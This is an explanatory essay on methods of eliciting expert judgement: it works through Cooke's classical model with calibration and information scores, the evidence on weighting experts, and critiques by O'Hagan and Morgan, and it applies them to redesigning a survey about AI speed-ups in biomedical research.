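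All of these methods don't settle whom to believe when experts disagree, and credentials help little. Hemming and Burgman write that years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings don't correlate with performance on relevant uncertain questions. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of forecasts about health technology, cites an analysis of German and Austrian Delphi studies in which people who rated their own knowledge highest were more optimistic than those who rated it somewhat lower. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* found slightly larger forecasting errors on studies in the researchers' own specialty (a score of 0.61, against 0.52 elsewhere), though the difference could be due to chance.

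### How Cooke's model scores an expert

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing experts instead of trusting their credentials. In his classical model, experts answer seed questions along with the questions of interest, and their scores on the seed questions determine how much weight their answers get. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the method.

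For each quantity, an expert gives three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the lowest, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one, and a 95% chance of lying below the highest. The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the truths in the long run. The calibration score measures how well the seed questions fit this pattern:

**D = 2 × M × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals**

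**calibration score = probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds D**

M is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell into a given interval, and p is the share that should have. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The table shows the calculation for two invented experts with ten seed questions each.

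| Interval | Expected share | Expert A: truths | s × ln(s/p) | Expert B: truths | s × ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% value to median | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 3 | −0.122 |
| Median to 95% value | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 3 | −0.122 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 4 | 0.832 |
| Sum | 1 | 10 | 0.044 | 10 | 0.588 |
| D (sum × 20) | | | 0.89 | | 11.8 |
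| Calibration score | | | 0.83 | | 0.008 |

Expert A has the highest score possible with ten questions. A score of 1 requires at least 20 questions, because a perfect match with only ten would need half a true value to fall in an interval. Expert B's problem is that four true values were above the highest values she gave, when she should expect only one in twenty to be. For a well-calibrated expert, this would happen four or more times in ten questions only about 0.1% of the time.

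The calibration score says nothing about how useful the ranges are. Someone who answers every question with an absurdly wide range, and whose medians are too high as often as too low, has truths of 0, 5, 5 and 0. That still gives a score of 0.55. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which rewards experts for concentrating their probability:

**information score = the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four intervals, averaged over all questions**

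Here r is the share of the scale that an interval covers. The scale for a question runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, extended by 10% at each end, and for seed questions it must also include the true value. On a fixed scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane calculate a score of about 1.2 for an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25, and 0.55 for one who answers 30, 50 and 70. A wide range can also score well. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15 because almost half of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

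The calibration score is the same whether experts give speed-ups or months, because it depends only on how many true values fall in each interval. The information score is the same for both only on a logarithmic scale. Hanea and Nane's rule of thumb is to use a logarithmic scale only when answers span more than four orders of magnitude, but on a linear scale the gap between 1x and 10x would count for less than the gap between 100x and 110x.

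Finally, analysts multiply the two scores and divide by the panel's total, so that the weights add up to 1:

**weight = (calibration × information) / the panel's total**

If A's information score is 0.55 and B's is 1.2, A's product is 0.46 and B's is 0.01. A gets 98% of the weight, although B's answers are much more precise. Analysts can also set a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight, and they usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score. Overconfident experts therefore lose influence, and dominant personalities gain none because the experts don't have to meet. The model offers less protection against anchoring. Experts supply their own quantiles, but a 5% value can still anchor the median.

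Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions, but one of them also gave four medians that were exactly right. The expert with the exact medians scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because a true value equal to the median is counted as below it. An expert who receives no weight can still improve the combined result. In a study of ice sheets, two experts received all the weight, but removing a third expert, who had none, lowered the combined calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3, because every expert's answers help set the scale.

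The weights are then used to average the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles instead is a common mistake. If one expert gives a range of 1–2x and another gives 60–100x, the average range is 30.5–51x, which contains no value that either expert considers likely.

### Does weighting beat a simple average?

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of 33 professional studies. However, this comparison favours performance weighting, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result.

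Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, ran a fairer test on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten questions). Performance weighting had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in 42 of the 49 studies, and its score was typically 1.6 times as high.

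The gain from performance weighting came from narrower ranges, but its calibration was somewhat worse. On the test questions, its average calibration score was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Neither score is bad, since perfect calibration would give an average of 0.5.

Cooke and colleagues report that weighting experts reduces the error of best estimates by 65% compared with a plain average of the experts' medians. The reduction is actually 39% (1 − 1/1.65), because the plain average's errors were typically 1.65 times as large as those of the weighted combination. Most of this reduction comes from combining the experts' whole distributions, which doesn't require seed questions. The plain average's errors were 1.46 times as large as those of an equal-weight combination of distributions, so weighting reduced errors only by a further factor of about 1.13. The comparison also doesn't separate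 the questions used to set the weights from those used to test them.

There is strong evidence that experts differ in skill. About three quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times. If good scores were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

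O'Hagan objects that the tests use some seed questions to predict performance on others, never on the quantities the studies were meant to estimate. Bolger and Rowe, whom Hanea and Nane cite as opponents of the model, argue in the title of one of their 2015 papers that only experimental evidence can determine whether unequal weights are useful. Cooke and colleagues partly accept the criticism, writing that the results might not extend to the questions of interest if experts' scores reflect something specific to the seed questions.

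The weights can also be unstable. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100%. A panel on AI speed-ups could therefore reach a different conclusion if the organisers replaced three questions.

O'Hagan also doubts that people can judge 5% and 95% values. He asked people on his courses how long a taxi driver should allow for a trip to Heathrow. Their first answer averaged about 90 minutes whether he asked for a time they were 95% confident of or one they were "almost sure" of. SHELF uses quartiles for this reason. But if people can't tell 95% from 99%, their answers to seed questions should at least show it, and SHELF has no such check.

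The evidence supports weighting experts by performance when good seed questions exist, and asking for whole distributions whether or not they exist. It doesn't show which protocol is best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical support for recommending one method over another on almost any choice, and O'Hagan notes that nobody has randomly assigned enough genuine experts to different protocols.

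### Morgan's case against combining experts

Morgan generally prefers not to combine experts' judgments, because an average may not represent anyone's view if the experts have different theories of how something works. O'Hagan asks of any combined distribution, "Whose probability distribution is this?" A mathematical average is nobody's, but the distribution SHELF produces represents the view of an imaginary impartial observer.

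Morgan warns most firmly against combining experts' answers before feeding them into a non-linear model. The formula for how long a research project takes is non-linear. Suppose a project has two steps of ten months each. One expert thinks AI will make both steps twice as fast, cutting the project to ten months. Another thinks it will make both 100 times as fast, cutting the project to 0.2 months. If analysts combine the answers for each step separately and treat the steps as independent, they give a 50% chance to one slow step and one fast one, for a total of 5.1 months, which neither expert expects. Running the formula once per expert keeps the two views separate and shows that the experts disagree about AI in general.

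In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan also discusses the need to develop and repeatedly test the questions before experts answer them. By that standard, a speed-up survey that takes a few minutes to fill in is a poll rather than a formal elicitation, even if every respondent is a leading scientist.

### What eight answers can support

Eight respondents is at the upper end of the range O'Hagan recommends for SHELF, but far too few for a poll. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for three results of the biomedical survey.

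| Result | Share of respondents | 95% interval for all such researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 call 25x too high for laboratory work | 88% | 47% to nearly 100% |
| 4 of 8 call 100x plausible for manuscripts | 50% | 16% to 84% |
| 0 of 8 call 100x too low for data analysis | 0% | 0% to 37% |

The lower limit is 47% because, if that share of researchers held the view, a random sample of eight would include seven or more of them 2.5% of the time. So even when seven of the eight agree, the profession could be evenly divided. The last row shows that even when all eight agree, more than a third of researchers could hold a view that none of the eight expressed.

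These intervals also assume that the eight experts are a random sample. They were authors in leading journals who agreed to answer questions about AI, and no formula can correct for that selection. The survey's 70 ratings can't be treated as independent observations either, since they come from the same eight people. One person's general enthusiasm about AI may have affected their ratings for all nine tasks.

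A random sample of about 100 researchers would narrow the interval to roughly ten percentage points on either side. For an elicitation, it makes more sense to choose people for their differences. If 20% of a field holds a certain view, there is a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that none of eight randomly chosen members holds it, but an organiser who knows the field can invite someone who does. Cooke and colleagues discourage mailing questionnaires to large numbers of experts when the aim is to measure uncertainty.

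### The biomedical questionnaire, redesigned

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) say structured protocols have spread slowly in their field because it lacks examples that fit real limits on time and money. The biomedical questionnaire would make a good example for AI speed-ups, because each respondent knows one finished project in detail. The following design combines IDEA's two rounds with Cooke's seed questions.

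Hanea and Nane warn that asking for an unfamiliar ratio makes a question much harder. Respondents should instead estimate how many months a task would have taken with the AI, and analysts can then calculate the speed-up. Respondents should also estimate how many months of their laboratory work no AI could have shortened. The scenario should describe the AI's abilities but not its speed, and should state for every task whether journals, committees and colleagues have adapted to the AI. One or two researchers outside the panel can test the wording.

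To keep the work manageable, the form could cover only laboratory work, publication, data analysis and manuscripts. These four tasks took 53 of the 72 months in the average project.

**Adding seed questions.** Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane advise at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more. They prefer questions from the same field whose answers will become known soon after the elicitation, and would use known results from a neighbouring field only as a last resort. The table applies their categories to AI.

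| Possible seed question | Category | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved in a laboratory trial that will report next month | Same field, future result | Organisers may not find one |
| Time for an analysis before and after a laboratory adopted AI, from unpublished records | Same field, known result | The analyses may differ in difficulty |
| Time saved in the next trial with software developers | Neighbouring field, future result | Software has no slow biological steps |
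| METR's 2025 trial with software developers | Neighbouring field, known result | Some respondents will know the answer |

The seed questions must use the same format as the survey's other questions. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who did well at estimating single quantities did worse at judging how quantities depend on each other, so skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. A respondent who will estimate her own project in months should therefore answer the seed questions in hours or months, and be told how long the work takes without AI.

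**Respondents should give a range before seeing any reference value.** In the first round, each respondent privately gives the shortest and longest plausible times, then the 5% and 95% values, and finally the median. Suppose a respondent's laboratory work took 20 months. She thinks that with the AI it would have had a 5% chance of taking less than 6 months and a 95% chance of taking less than 18, with a median of 12. As a speed-up, her range is 1.1x to 3.3x, with a median of 1.7x. The original form would only have let her tick that 25x was an overestimate.

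The eight respondents are too few to divide into groups and should not be shown arbitrary numbers, so the organisers could test for anchoring on about 75 other scientists. All of them would judge the same standard project, and each would be randomly assigned to see 10x, 100x or no number first. With 25 people per group, the experiment would probably detect an anchoring effect of average size. If the answers moved strongly with the number, the original survey's "plausible" ratings would deserve much less weight.

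After the first round, panelists receive all 20 published speed-ups, from 1.3x to 225x, and the baseline for each, but not the answers to any seed questions. They also see each other's ranges and reasons, without names. A facilitator then asks the people with the most extreme answers to explain them, in a video call if necessary.

The comments in the original survey show what such a discussion could add. One respondent had spent twelve months optimising the wrong thing, which might prompt others to ask whether a wiser AI would have spared them some of their own experiments. Another had to wait three months to measure an effect, which sets a firm lower limit on how long that work takes. Neither comment could influence other respondents in that survey.

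Morgan's card-sorting exercise could replace the ratings of twelve limiting factors. Experts sort cards, each naming one factor, first by how strongly the factor influences the result and then by how much it adds to their uncertainty. A three-month wait might rank high in the first order and low in the second, because everyone knows how long it takes. Experts could not express this difference on the original form.

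**Respondents then answer again in private.** The respondent from the example now thinks the AI might have advised against a failed series of experiments. She lowers her 5% value from 6 months to 3 and keeps her 95% value at 18, so her range becomes 1.1x to 6.7x. She has become less certain, which is a good result of a discussion. The organisers should publish both rounds, every individual range, and the combined distribution with equal and with performance-based weights. If the two combinations differ greatly, readers can see which experts and seed questions are responsible.

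This process would take each respondent many hours, rather than one sitting with a web form. It would still produce only eight people's judgements, but readers would know what those people expected, how sure they were, and how well they had estimated measured speed-ups.

### Skill at judging today's AI may not carry over

The main difficulty remains that Cooke's model assumes experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. Here, the seed questions are about existing AI, while the questions of interest are about future AI. Hanea and Nane write that researchers don't yet know how well experts can extrapolate even to neighbouring subjects. In one of their examples, a parasite had been newly found in a species of oyster, so the seed questions had to cover other pairings of parasite and oyster. An AI that can run a whole research project may differ from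 today's assistants far more than one such pairing differs from another.

The weights could even make the answer worse. An expert who thinks AI never helps much might always answer between 0.8x and 1.5x. If most of the seed questions come from trials that found small effects, she will score very well and may receive nearly all the weight. Her low estimate for future AI would then dominate the panel, even though she would have given the same estimate however capable the AI was. Seed questions from the most impressive demonstrations would favour an enthusiast in the same way. The organisers' choice of seed questions could influence the result as much as the choice of 100x and 25x did in the original form, but less visibly.

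People become well calibrated mainly through practice with feedback. A 2021 study, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, gives weather forecasters as an example of an especially well-calibrated group and links overconfidence to how often people learn the results of their predictions. Nobody can get such feedback about AI that doesn't exist yet, but a panel could predict the speed-ups that trials will measure with the next generation of models, see the results, and then predict the generation after that. If the same people did well each time, their skill would have carried over from one generation to the next, though it might not extend further ahead.

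The other remedy is to separate what the experts can know from what they can't. The time needed for cell growth, patient follow-up and ethics review doesn't depend on the AI's abilities, and organisers can easily find seed questions about it. Biologists who do well on those questions could estimate how much of a project's time can't be shortened, while people who study AI estimate the rest. If the biologists conclude that six months of a 72-month project can't be shortened, the speed-up can't exceed 12x, even if the estimates about AI are wrong.
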